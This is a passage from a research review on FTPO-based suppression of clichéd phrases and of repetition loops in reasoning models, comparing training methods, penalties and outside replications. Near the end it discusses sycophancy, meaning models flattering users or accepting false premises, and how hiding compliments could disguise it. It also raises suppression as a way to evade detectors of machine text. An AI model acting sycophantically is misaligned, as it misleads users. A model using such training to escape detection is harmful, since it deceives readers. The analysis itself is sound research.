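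Token-level variants of DPO are missing too. Nguyen and colleagues describe one, TDPO, which adds a KL constraint at each token and aims for finer control over diversity. Paech and colleagues reject this kind of constraint on theoretical grounds, so a version of TDPO adapted to this task would have tested their argument.

Some simpler alternatives would also be worth including in the comparison. The sampler produces whole stories without banned phrases, which could be used for ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Unlikelihood training, which the paper cites as related work, needs only the rejected tokens. Prompting the model to avoid its worst clichés requires no training, but Paech and colleagues do not measure its effect alongside the four methods.

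### What the judges could not see

Paech created both the long-form benchmark and EQ-Bench, which supplied a second set of 96 writing prompts. On these prompts, the four methods performed much as they had in the main test. This shows that the results do not depend on the Reddit prompts, though the uncertainty is larger because the set is small. Both sets test creative writing, so the effect of FTPO on the phrasing of business letters, explanations or news summaries remains unknown. Paech and colleagues suggest other domains for future work.

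GPT-5 judged one story at a time, so its scores could not reflect how many stories had a heroine called Elara. Its instructions mentioned repetition but not clichés. These limits may explain why removing over 90% of the banned patterns raised Gemma's score by only 1.1 points. GPT-5 may also overuse the words it should be detecting, since the most overused words are much the same across models.

Human readers would notice different things, but no people rated the stories, and Paech and colleagues call for a replication with human raters. The result is hard to predict, because Juzek and Ward's raters showed a slight and uncertain preference for overused words. People who read a single story might not mind a stock phrase that irritates someone who has read fifty, so a useful experiment would give each reader a batch of stories from the same model.

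Paech and colleagues also compared models' output as a whole. They drew up new lists of overused patterns for many models and some human authors, then grouped them by how similar the lists were. The FTPO version of Gemma was closer to the human authors than any other model was. Because the lists were new, this result does not depend only on the original banlist, but it still covers only single words and short sequences, the kinds of pattern the training targeted.

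Random variation is also hard to judge, because the main table gives one figure per setting and no error margins. The charts show 95% confidence intervals for writing quality, but these may cover differences between stories and not between training runs. In the separate experiments on FTPO's settings, the default run suppressed 84.5% of banned patterns, compared with 83.4 to 92.4% in the main table and 94.4% in the β test. The data and stopping points differed, so this range doesn't measure random variation, but it suggests that FTPO's two-point lead in suppression at 8,000 patterns is weak evidence of a real difference. Its leads in writing quality and long-form score are much larger.

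### A test in German

Most of the evidence on phrase suppression comes from the method's inventors. Liquid AI has used FTPO independently, but to reduce repetition loops. *gemma-3-12b-it-antislop-de* (2026), a model page from the hosting company Featherless, describes an outside attempt to suppress phrases. The developer PhilflowIO adapted FTPO to German and trained Gemma 3 12B to avoid the clichés of website and marketing copy.

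| Version | Banned phrases per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| Untrained Gemma | 38.64 |
| Untrained Gemma with an instruction to avoid clichés | 21.04 |
| Trained Gemma with the instruction | 6.27 |

Together, the instruction and the training removed 84% of the banned phrases, similar to the rates in the Antislop experiments. The instruction alone removed 46%, a good result for almost no effort, so a prompt belongs among the methods compared.

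The quality results are worse than those of Paech and colleagues. The trained model made occasional grammatical errors and wrote worse sentences. It scored 60.6 on a measure of structural clichés, where lower is better, compared with 33.7 for the untrained model with the instruction. Language models judging the texts blind consistently preferred the untrained model with the instruction. Featherless recommends the trained model only if a person edits the text afterwards. The trained model also returns to its earlier writing patterns without the instruction, which is surprising for a method that changes the weights.

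German may make the task harder. The article before a noun often shows the noun's gender, so when training discourages a noun, its replacement has to fit the article already in the text. But overtraining is another possible explanation, because the page gives no training settings and an earlier version of the model had produced made-up product claims and collapsed into broken text. This is one developer's adaptation, apparently tested on only 36 texts, and the page is a summary on a hosting site. It does not refute the results for English fiction, but it gives no reason to assume that they carry over to other languages and kinds of writing.

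## Breaking repetition loops in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer. Sometimes a model repeats a passage such as "Wait, let me reconsider" until it reaches the length limit, so the user gets no answer and pays for thousands of useless tokens. Liquid AI calls these repetitions "doom loops". Like a stock phrase, a doom loop begins at a particular token, so the company adapted FTPO to train against such loops and named the method Antidoom.

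### Why models fall back on repetition

Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, tested nine open reasoning models on problems from AIME, an American high-school maths contest. They counted an answer as looping if the same 30-gram, a run of 30 consecutive units of text, appeared at least 20 times. All nine models looped under greedy sampling (a temperature of 0), where the program always picks the most probable token. The results for six of them were:

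| Model | Looping answers |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |

The OpenThinker3 models learned from text written by QwQ-32B. If they had learned perfectly, they would loop as rarely as QwQ-32B does, so Pipis and colleagues attribute much of the looping to errors in learning. OpenThinker3-1.5B also looped more often on harder problems, in 51% of its answers to the hardest and 13% of its answers to the easiest.

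Such errors can produce a loop. Suppose the teacher takes the correct next step 70% of the time and returns to earlier steps the other 30%. The student easily learns to return to earlier steps but cannot tell the correct next step from four wrong ones, so it splits the 70% evenly among all five, giving each 14%. Returning, at 30%, becomes the most probable choice, and greedy sampling picks it every time.

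Pipis and colleagues reproduced this with a small model trained to navigate a graph in which five paths led away from a junction. Under greedy sampling, the model kept returning to the start and reached the goal in 5.5% of cases, whereas choosing a path at random would have succeeded in 20%. When the training examples also explored wrong paths, a temperature of 1 raised accuracy to 72%, but the routes were still 2.7 times as long as a perfect learner's. Higher temperatures let the model escape loops but did not teach it the correct step.

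Loops also appeared when no step was hard to learn. In another experiment, the training data contained random choices among the five paths, and the model learned to give them nearly equal probabilities. But it tended to rank the same path highest on each return to the junction, so with greedy sampling it kept taking the same dead end.

One real example fits the first explanation well. OpenThinker3-1.5B, the student model, got stuck in a loop on a problem about pairs of letters. Pipis and colleagues cut its answer off just before the final loop and had the student and its teacher each continue from there 50 times at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-5, acting as judge, found a useful insight in 34 of the teacher's continuations and one of the student's.

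According to Liquid AI, an uncertain model can fall back on words that are common in reasoning text, such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", and restart the same line of thought. In an early version of the company's LFM2.5-2.6B model, " the" began 11.4% of loops, " So" 4.5%, "Alternatively" 3.2%, "Wait" 2.6% and " But" 2.5%. Together, these five tokens began only about a quarter of the loops.

### How a loop sustains itself

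Once a passage has appeared a few times, the model assigns a higher probability to repeating it. If the passage has 20 tokens and each has a probability of 90%, the model repeats the whole passage only 12% of the time. At 99% per token, this rises to 82%, and at 99.9% to 98%. Lower temperatures make the loop harder to escape. If one other token has the remaining 1%, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.67 raises the repeated token's probability from 99% to 99.9%. Liquid AI saw significant looping at 0.67.

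In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied this change inside the models. When a loop began, uncertainty about the next token fell sharply towards zero, and the internal states at matching points in successive repeats became almost identical. Most of the model's attention went to the beginning of the text and to the latest tokens. In a loop, the latest tokens are repetitions, so they make further repetition more likely.

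The graph experiments suggest how a model might acquire this tendency. Pipis and colleagues replaced one training example in a thousand with a pure loop. The model behaved normally at first, but once it had started looping, its probability of going back climbed towards 1. In a model trained without those examples, the probability stayed roughly constant. Some passages in web text repeat many times, so pre-training could have a similar effect.

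Duan and colleagues also built LoopBench, a set of 700 problems designed to provoke loops, such as long division to many decimal places and logical paradoxes. They found that loops of repeated digits were common in every type of model, while loops of repeated statements were largely confined to reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B repeated statements in 45% of its answers, but no base or instruction-tuned model did so in more than 3%.

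Before the models began repeating their wording, they were often already repeating the same ideas in different words. "But" and "Wait" became unusually frequent at this stage and received more attention than usual. Duan and colleagues conclude that these words help drive the loop. But a model stuck for some other reason would also write "Wait" more often, so the timing alone doesn't establish the cause.

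Loop rates depend heavily on how researchers measure them. The same DeepSeek model looped in 49% of answers to AIME problems when Pipis and colleagues tested it with greedy decoding, but in only 6.7% when Duan and colleagues used different sampling settings and a different definition of a loop. When Pipis and colleagues relaxed their definition to a 10-gram appearing ten times, the rate for QwQ-32B rose from 4% to 49%. Nearly all the additional cases they inspected were harmless, such as the repeated use of a formula.

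### From a loop to a training example

Antidoom first has the model answer maths and coding prompts at a low temperature. A program then looks for a section of text that repeats at least four times, over at least 60 characters. When it finds one, it uses the first token of the first repeat as the rejected token.

Suppose the model writes "Wait, let me check the case n = 3 again" five times in a row. The first check may be sensible, so it stays in the prefix. The prefix ends just before the second "Wait", which becomes the rejected token. The chosen tokens are up to 20 of the most probable alternatives at that position, after filtering out very short or non-alphanumeric tokens. By the fifth repeat, "Wait" might have almost all the probability, leaving few alternatives worth learning.

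The prefix is more informative here than in phrase suppression, where training rejects "voice" for starting "voice barely above a whisper" even though the prefix contains no sign of the cliché. When training rejects the second "Wait" in a loop, the prefix already contains the passage about to recur, which can help the model distinguish this "Wait" from a useful one. The signal is imperfect because the sentence might have continued "Wait, what about n = 4?"

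The program then balances the examples so that a few tokens do not dominate. Liquid AI warns that suppressing "Wait", "So" and "the" too strongly makes the model reason worse. Without balancing, a set of 20,000 examples for LFM2.5-2.6B would include almost 2,300 that reject " the", all changing the same row of the output layer. A model that never wrote "the" could not write normal English. "Wait" is easier to avoid, but a model that stopped writing it might also stop correcting its mistakes.

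Liquid AI also balances the chosen tokens, which makes the model less likely to start overusing one of them instead. For example, "Alternatively" is a natural replacement for "Wait", but it is also among the most common tokens to start a loop, and the filters described in the post would not exclude it.

Training uses the FTPO loss and usually takes one pass through the data. Liquid AI applies LoRA at ranks of 128 to 256 to the attention and feed-forward matrices and the output layer, whereas Paech and colleagues mostly trained only the last five layers and the output layer. For LFM2.5-2.6B, collecting the examples took about an hour on eight AMD MI325 processors, and training took one to two hours on a single processor.

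### Loop rates and test scores

| Model | Loop rate before | Loop rate after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-2.6B, early version | 10.2% | 1.4% | 86% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, greedy sampling | 22.9% | 1% | 96% |

Liquid AI reports that both models' benchmark scores rose after training, most at low temperatures, where the untrained models looped most. Before training, LFM2.5-2.6B scored better as the temperature rose and loops became rarer. After training, it did best with nearly greedy sampling, and its scores dropped at a temperature of 1. These results suggest that, at least for the two models tested, much of the benefit of higher temperatures came from avoiding loops, whereas developers often recommend them for reasoning models on the theory that they help a model explore.

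The post attributes the higher scores entirely to the reduction in looping, since the training examples teach the model nothing new about maths or code. This is plausible because an answer that never ends usually scores zero. But training also changes how often the model writes words like "Wait" in answers that would not have looped, which could make those answers better or worse. Comparing scores before and after training on only the problems where the untrained model did not loop would show any such effect.

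The results also come from the developer, Sam Paech, who is the first author of the Antislop paper. His post gives neither the number of test answers nor any error margins.

### Stopping at 35%

Liquid AI stops training when preference accuracy reaches 35%. Stopping there typically cut loop rates from 20–30% to 1–2% with little damage to the model, while longer training tended to make the model worse and often created new loops. For phrase suppression, the published Gemma configuration sets this threshold at 85%.

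The low figure is surprising, given that training removed 96% of Qwen3.5-4B's loops. The rejected token is still ahead in about two-thirds of the training examples when training stops, so one would expect greedy sampling to keep choosing it in similar situations. The number of chosen tokens may explain the difference. If an example counts as a win only when the alternatives do well as a group, a single alternative may already lead in many of the losses, and that is enough for greedy sampling to avoid the rejected token. Training may also prevent loops earlier in the text, by making the model slightly less likely to write "Wait" each time it is stuck. Liquid AI does not discuss the discrepancy.

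Several differences could explain why loop training has to stop so much earlier. It changes more of the model's layers, and it rejects common words that careful reasoning needs. Errors can also do more harm in reasoning, because a mistake in a long calculation can make the final answer wrong, while a mistake in a story may spoil only one sentence.

### Repetition penalties

The usual remedy for loops is a repetition penalty, which requires no training. It lowers the logits of tokens that have already appeared, normally by dividing positive logits by a fixed number and multiplying negative ones by it. Dividing a logit of 20 by 1.1 lowers it to 18.2, which cuts the token's odds relative to an unpenalised token by a factor of about six. Dividing by 1.3 cuts them by a factor of about 100, but for a token with a logit of 10 the factor is only ten. Adding a constant to all logits leaves every probability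 unchanged but changes the effect of the penalty, so its strength is partly arbitrary. Presence and frequency penalties avoid this problem by subtracting a fixed amount. A presence penalty subtracts it once for each token that has appeared, and a frequency penalty subtracts it once for every appearance.

All these penalties also discourage repetition that a text needs. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) set the repetition penalty to 1.30 on Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model, and asked it for a program in the language Rust. In 22 of 30 attempts, the model wrote increasingly broken code until it reached the length limit. After using the correct command "writeln!", it switched to "writable!", which does not exist. The penalty also corrupted refusals, changing "I cannot help with that" to "I cannot help with thus". A penalty of 1.15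 still reduced repetition in several cases and did not affect the code.

A penalty can also be too weak to end a loop. If the repeating token has a probability of 99.99%, subtracting 1.5 from its logit only lowers the probability to 99.96%. According to *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026), a loop remains locked as long as the token's log-odds stay above a threshold after the penalty. DRY penalises longer repeated sequences more heavily, so its penalty should eventually grow large enough to end the loop, but certain tokens interrupt its count of the repeated sequence's length. These tokens are especially common in structured output, where loops are also most frequent, so the penalty there may never grow large enough. DRY also lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks by up to 14.2 points.

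In a long text, most common tokens have already appeared, so a penalty also lowers the probability of the alternatives to the loop. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) describes an extreme case, a model with a vocabulary of only 256 byte values. All the common bytes appear within a few steps, and presence and frequency penalties had no effect on the model's loops.

Penalties can still be useful with the right settings. *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts* (2026) tested a presence penalty of 1.5 on a model that had lost many of its components to save memory. With the penalty, the model solved 86 coding problems, up from 71, and 25 of its answers looped to the length limit, down from 44. The penalty covered the previous 20,480 tokens. The program's default window of 64 tokens would have missed many of the loops, because the repeated blocks were longer.

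A program could instead intervene only when a loop seems likely. Duan and colleagues used the models' internal states to predict loops of repeated statements, and caught 64 to 76% of them, on average 36 to 51 sentences before the repetition began. Their method also raised false alarms for 24 to 34% of normal answers, which an automatic interruption would disturb needlessly.

### Reinforcement learning and weight edits

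Reinforcement learning can target loops directly by penalising repetition in the reward. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) calculates the share of n-grams in an answer that repeat earlier ones, and subtracts from the reward once this share passes a threshold. Too low a threshold would penalise ordinary mathematical notation. Liquid AI argues that such rewards need careful calibration and that generating fresh answers throughout training is expensive, but does not directly compare costs or results.

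Rewarding good answers does not necessarily remove loops. Phi-4-reasoning, a Microsoft model, looped in 43% of answers in the greedy test by Pipis and colleagues, and a version with some additional reinforcement learning looped in 45%. These models often found the answer and then kept repeating that they were about to present it. Combining DPO with reinforcement learning may work better. *LFM 2.5*, a secondhand summary of Liquid AI's work on smaller models, credits the combination with reducing loops from 15% to under 1%.

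Lazaridis and colleagues edited the weights of four Gemma 4 models without any training. They looked for neurons that contributed to loops and switched off or altered some of them, only three out of 430,080 in the E4B model. In the 26B model, a mixture of experts that uses only some of its components for each token, they disabled three of these components instead. On prompts and random seeds not used for the selection, loops fell from 46 to 12 in 384 answers. When answers could run longer, the two larger models still got caught in endless self-correction over facts they could not recall. This is consistent with the view of Pipis and colleagues that looping often starts with something the model has failed to learn.

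### Tests outside Liquid AI

The developer jiguack, in *qwen35-9b-antidoom-qlora*, trained Qwen3.5-9B with Antidoom on 5,361 examples and compared the result with a repetition penalty. The test used 153 maths problems and a limit of about 8,000 tokens:

| Version | Correct answers | Loop rate |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 55.6% | 48.4% |
| Untrained, repetition penalty of 1.10 | 63.4% | 12.4% |
| Trained to 60% preference accuracy | 68.0% | 26.8% |
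| Trained, with the penalty | 69.9% | 7.2% |

The penalty removed more loops than training did, but training produced more correct answers. According to jiguack, the penalty can prevent a model from stating its conclusion, because doing so often means repeating something from its working. The trained versions also ran with compressed working memory, though compression made no difference to the untrained model's loop rate.

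These results support Antidoom's main claim but show much weaker suppression than Liquid AI found. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, training in three stages raised accuracy from 72.5% to 86.9% and reduced the share of answers that looped from 57.5% to 34%. The model, the training examples and the definition of a loop all differed from Liquid AI's, and any of these differences could explain the weaker suppression.

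Training beyond 35% preference accuracy did not ruin this model. At the shorter limit, continuing from 60% to 80% reduced loops from 26.8% to 19.6% and left answer accuracy almost unchanged. At the longer limit, answer accuracy fell from 86.7% to 83.3%, a difference of only one answer on a set of 30 problems.

The page is self-published, and jiguack has withdrawn some earlier claims after discovering that 70 of the original 100 test problems had been used to create training examples. The new figures exclude such problems. Two training runs with identical settings still differed by six points in accuracy, about as much as the 6.5-point difference between combining training with the penalty and using the penalty alone.

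For problems with a short final answer, an even simpler method was to insert the words "The final answer is" and the opening of an answer box when the untrained model's reasoning ended or ran out of space. On 49 AIME problems, this raised accuracy from 55.1% to 71.4% without making any correct answer wrong. It does not shorten the loops, so the model still wastes tokens on them.

*Jais 3* (2026), from another developer, describes six Arabic-centred models, the largest with 375 billion parameters. Each model goes through a short FTPO stage to suppress loops, after supervised fine-tuning and before reinforcement learning. This order makes sense because a looping answer uses up the whole token budget during reinforcement learning and earns no reward for a correct result.

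## Whether the habit is removed or only replaced

Suppression rates and loop rates count only the patterns that training targeted. A model could score well on both by leaving out a word the user asked for, or by replacing one cliché with another. It could also keep the tendency behind the cliché and express it in different words.

### Asking for a banned phrase

Paech and colleagues tested FTPO, DPO, token banning and the sampler on requests for stories that used a banned phrase exactly three times. An ideal method would remove the phrases from ordinary stories but keep them in the requested ones. The sampler came close to this at a ban strength of 0.4. They make the same general claim for "our methods", which include FTPO, but discuss only the sampler's result in detail.

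The way the other methods work suggests what to expect of them. Token banning blocks a token even when the prompt asks for it, so the model can write the phrase only by building it from other tokens. With default settings, FTPO divided the odds of a rejected token against a chosen one by about 170 on average, whereas the sampler at 0.4 divides them by 10,000. In the tapestry essay, "Tapestry" was about 2,000 times as likely as "Mural". After a change of FTPO's average size, it would still be 11 times as likely, so the essay could keep its subject. This assumes that training shifts the odds by the same factor when the user has named the word, which may not be true. DPO at a β of 0.1 keeps lowering the rejected token's odds after that token has lost its lead, so it is more likely to block a phrase that the user wants.

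A quoted phrase is an easy case, because the model only has to copy it. Words that suit a text but were not requested are harder to test. For example, "stammered" is one of Gemma's most overused words, but it is the right verb for a character with a stammer.

*Artificial Epanorthosis* argues that training should aim to match how often people use the "not X, but Y" construction in each genre, instead of eliminating it. In its small English sample, speeches by Claude models contained the construction 33.5 times per 10,000 words, compared with 14.9 in human speeches. In informal answers to questions, the models used it 1.3 times per 10,000 words and people 8.2 times, so banning it there would widen the gap. Neither difference would remain significant after correcting for the seven genres tested.

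A suppression rate doesn't measure how close the model comes to the target, which is the human rate. If training removed 90% of the occurrences of every pattern, "heart hammered ribs" would fall from 1,192 times the human rate to 119 times, which is still far too often. The "not X, but Y" construction would fall from 6.3 times the human rate to 0.63, so the model would use it less than people do.

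One way to adjust the strength after training is to scale the LoRA adapter by a factor α. *Artificial Epanorthosis* tried this in Italian with an adapter for Qwen2.5-7B that had learned from plainly worded examples. The figures are uses of the construction per 10,000 words:

| α | Speeches | Promotional text | Arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (adapter off) | 64.5 | 68.5 | 51.3 |
| 0.25 | 33.3 | 96.0 | 38.2 |
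| 0.5 | 0.0 | 32.7 | 37.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.0 | 7.7 | 12.3 |
| 1 | 0.0 | 14.1 | 0.0 |
| Human rate | about 14 | – | about 12 |

With the adapter scaled to 0.75, the construction appears in arguments at the human rate but has already disappeared from speeches. The exact figures are unreliable because there were only two prompts per genre, but they suggest that no single setting suits every kind of text. FTPO also trains a LoRA adapter, so the same scaling should be possible, but Paech and colleagues do not report trying it.

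### New favourites

With FTPO, the number of chosen tokens determines how strong the next favourite can become. Suppose that every chosen token ends up exactly 2 logits ahead of the rejected one and that no other token has any probability:

| Number of chosen tokens | Probability of each | Probability of the rejected token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.1% | 11.9% |
| 4 | 24.2% | 3.3% |
| 20 | 5.0% | 0.7% |

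With only one chosen token, training would replace "Elara" with another name. With four, each name would appear in about a quarter of the stories, which can still be too often. Suppose "Isolde" rises to 24.2% where "Elara" used to have 91%, and people write "Isolde" ten times as often as "Elara". The model would then use "Isolde" about 2,300 times as often as people do, a higher ratio than for "stammered". To prevent this, the pipeline removes some examples with very common chosen tokens, but the Gemma configuration sets the strength of this correction to 0.2, compared with 0.8 for rejected tokens.

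A model may also replace a banned phrase with a close variant. Paech and colleagues cite a study by Jon and colleagues (2023) in which machine translation models got round bans with small spelling changes or related forms of the same word. A banlist that contains "flickered" does not automatically cover "flickering", and the pipeline's filter lets through any alternative not on the list. Training may then raise the score of a near-synonym.

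Repeating the pipeline is meant to catch such replacements, because the program counts again after the model has written under the ban. According to the configuration, the pipeline should run for at least two rounds, which is enough to catch most overused patterns. However, the first round only compiles the banlist, and the published settings for Gemma allow no automatic additions after the first count. A word that replaced "flickered" would therefore stay off the list, and the suppression rate would not include it.

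The evidence suggests that FTPO did not just exchange one set of clichés for another. Gemma's vocabulary stayed about as varied as before, and in a fresh count of overused patterns, the trained model was closer to human authors than any other model was. Neither result shows what replaced a particular phrase. A list of the words and phrases whose frequency rose most after training would show this directly.

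Liquid AI observed replacement in its work on repetition loops. After one round of training, the tokens that used to start loops became less likely, but other tokens began to start loops elsewhere. The company found that another round, using examples of the new loops, reduced looping further, but it does not say by how much. Training longer on the original examples is no substitute for another round, because those examples only show where the model failed before the first one.

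### The same story in different words

Replacing words does not necessarily change what a story is about. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran et al., 2026) compared human short stories with stories that five language models wrote from similar premises. It used language models to describe each story by 304 features, then trained a classifier on the 257 that concern narrative choices rather than style. The classifier distinguished human from machine stories with a macro-F1 of 93.2%, which is the average over the two classes of a score that penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

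Machine stories were more alike and more tidily plotted than human stories. Of the machine stories, 79% had no subplots, compared with 57% of human stories, and the narrator explained the theme in 77%, compared with 52%. Machine stories also conveyed emotion through bodily sensations in 81% of cases, compared with 38% for human stories. This last habit produces phrases like "heart hammered against his ribs". A model that can no longer write that phrase may give the character a tight chest or cold sweat instead, which a phrase count would record as an improvement.

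Russell and colleagues also tested whether better prose would hide the difference. They had Gemini rewrite clichés, purple prose and other faults in 278 of its own stories, and the classifier's score fell only from 95.5% to 93.9%. The small drop is not surprising, because the rewriting did not change the plots. FTPO acts while a model writes, so a different word could lead to a different plot, but the loss does not reward this.

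Prompts may not help much either. *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) describes a study by Rettberg and Wigers in which one model wrote 11,800 stories about different countries. Most followed the same plot, in which someone in a small town resolves a minor conflict by reconnecting with tradition and organising community events. The paper also cites a study in which expert prompting changed which conventions appeared but did not reliably make the plots seem more diverse.

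Em dashes are a smaller example of a habit that can persist when formatting is banned. *The Last Fingerprint* attributes their frequency to training text full of headings, lists and other formatting. When its prompts forbade formatting, headings and lists almost disappeared from the answers of all 12 models tested, but GPT-4.1 still wrote 9.1 em dashes per 1,000 words, down from 10.62. Since the rate did not rise, the dashes were not replacing the formatting. An explicit ban on em dashes reduced GPT-4.1's rate to 3.86, about the median of the eight human essays used for comparison. The two habits therefore respond to different instructions, but the experiment does not establish that they have a common cause.

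### Removing the cause

FTPO lowers the score of a phrase without changing what made the phrase common. OpenAI traced its models' frequent mentions of goblins to a reward, so it could remove that reward and filter the training data. This kind of correction also covers words nobody has thought to ban. A reward that favours creatures can promote "raccoon" as readily as "goblin", and a banlist needs a separate entry for each.

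Only a developer with access to the rewards and data can make such a correction, and it affects only later training. Models that have already learned the habit keep it, as GPT-5.5 did. FTPO suits people who have a model's weights but not its training history, and developers who cannot find the cause or afford to repeat the training. If a model runs on someone else's servers, users can apply the sampler only if the service reports the probabilities of alternative tokens. Otherwise they can add an instruction to the prompt or choose among several outputs. In the Italian tests of *Artificial Epanorthosis*, a one-line instruction reduced the "not X, but Y" construction by 48 to 72%, depending on the genre.

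*Artificial Epanorthosis* recommends adding preference pairs that favour plainer phrasing to a model's main preference training, because this would address the cause, but its experiment shows that the pairs alone may not be enough. An adapter trained with DPO on 570 pairs learned to rank them correctly, but its use of the construction in new texts rose from 60.3 to 68.9 per 10,000 words. Supervised training on a larger set of plain answers reduced it from 75.4 to 1.7. Both are single pilot runs, so the increase under DPO may be noise, but high preference accuracy did not guarantee a change in what the model wrote.

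If a developer applies FTPO and then resumes reinforcement learning with the reward that produced the habit, the phrase will probably return. Suppressing the phrase could still help future models by keeping it out of text that developers reuse as training data. Both points are inferences from how the methods work, and none of the FTPO experiments tested them.

### Flattery without the compliments

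Some phrases annoy readers because they are signs of a deeper problem. A model that calls every question brilliant may also agree with claims it should correct. Sycophancy includes both flattery and excessive agreement. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) distinguishes open praise from implicit forms of affirmation, such as accepting the user's framing of a problem, and points out that praise and agreement can each occur without the other. A banlist can remove familiar compliments, but it doesn't address a model's acceptance of false premises.

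Evidence suggests that models represent praise and agreement separately. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) tested models on simple arithmetic and factual questions that the models knew the answers to. They calculated directions in each model's internal space for praise, correct agreement and sycophantic agreement by subtracting the average internal state without each behaviour from the average state with it. The praise direction was nearly at right angles to the other two. Adding it to the internal state of Qwen3-30B made the model praise users much more but barely changed how often it agreed with them. Two other models behaved similarly.

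Work by Vennemeyer and colleagues makes it plausible that a model could lose its compliments and still give in to users who are wrong. The evidence is indirect, because their main experiment increased praise in a model that already almost never agreed with false claims, rather than removing praise from a sycophantic model and measuring the sycophancy that remained. They also changed the model's internal states, whereas FTPO trains on the first token of a phrase.

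The way FTPO chooses alternatives is another reason to expect the behaviour to survive. If the model is about to compliment the user and the banlist excludes "brilliant", the next most probable words may be "wonderful" and "insightful". The pipeline checks that these are plausible and absent from the list, but it doesn't check whether they are less flattering. Removing only the most obvious compliments could make sycophancy harder for users to notice.

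Training on a few tokens can change behaviour when those tokens express the behaviour. In *TD-DPO*, Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026) worked on models for therapy with autistic children, where affirming a child's wrong answer can reinforce the mistake. They used language models to build 912 pairs of short replies, each with a sycophantic reply and a version minimally edited to remove the sycophancy. In training, they gave extra weight to the tokens in the rejected, sycophantic reply that differed from the edited one. GPT-4.1 judged 58–64% of test replies free of sycophancy after supervised training, 79–87% after ordinary DPO and 88–92% with the extra weighting. A human expert gave similar scores.

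In these pairs, the edit can change a reply from accepting the wrong answer to asking the question again, whereas replacing "brilliant" with "insightful" would not. The test also covered only the two kinds of mistake used in training, so it does not show that the models became less sycophantic in general. ConfPO, which selects tokens by the model's confidence, reached only 68–73%. Lai and colleagues explain that its selection covered only about 60% of the sycophantic tokens, which supports the concern that selecting by confidence can miss the tokens that matter.

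### Minority styles and text detection

Paech and colleagues name two possible harms: the method could accidentally suppress legitimate dialects or minority styles, and people could use it to try to evade detectors of machine-written text. The first harm follows from how the pipeline defines overuse. If a dialect is rare in the human baseline, its expressions will have high ratios whenever a model writes in it, even if they are all authentic. Expressions from a dialect missing from the baseline would also qualify for the 480 places that Gemma's banlist reserves for patterns without a ratio.

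The main safeguard, human review of the banlist, works only if the reviewer recognises the dialect. Paech and colleagues also mention soft bans, but ban strength is a sampler setting with no equivalent in a model already trained with FTPO. The published configuration merges the adapter into the saved weights, so someone who downloads that version cannot simply switch the suppression off.

The effect on detection is unknown, because Paech and colleagues leave it to future work. Fine-tuning a model to imitate human style reduced the detection rate for creative writing from 97% to 3% in a study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, cited by Russell and colleagues. Removing a list of phrases is a smaller change and might have less effect. Narrative features could still reveal a machine-written story after such training, but the stories in *StoryScope* average nearly 5,000 words, and a short email or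 review would contain little narrative to analyse. None of the safeguards in the Antislop paper addresses evasion of detection.
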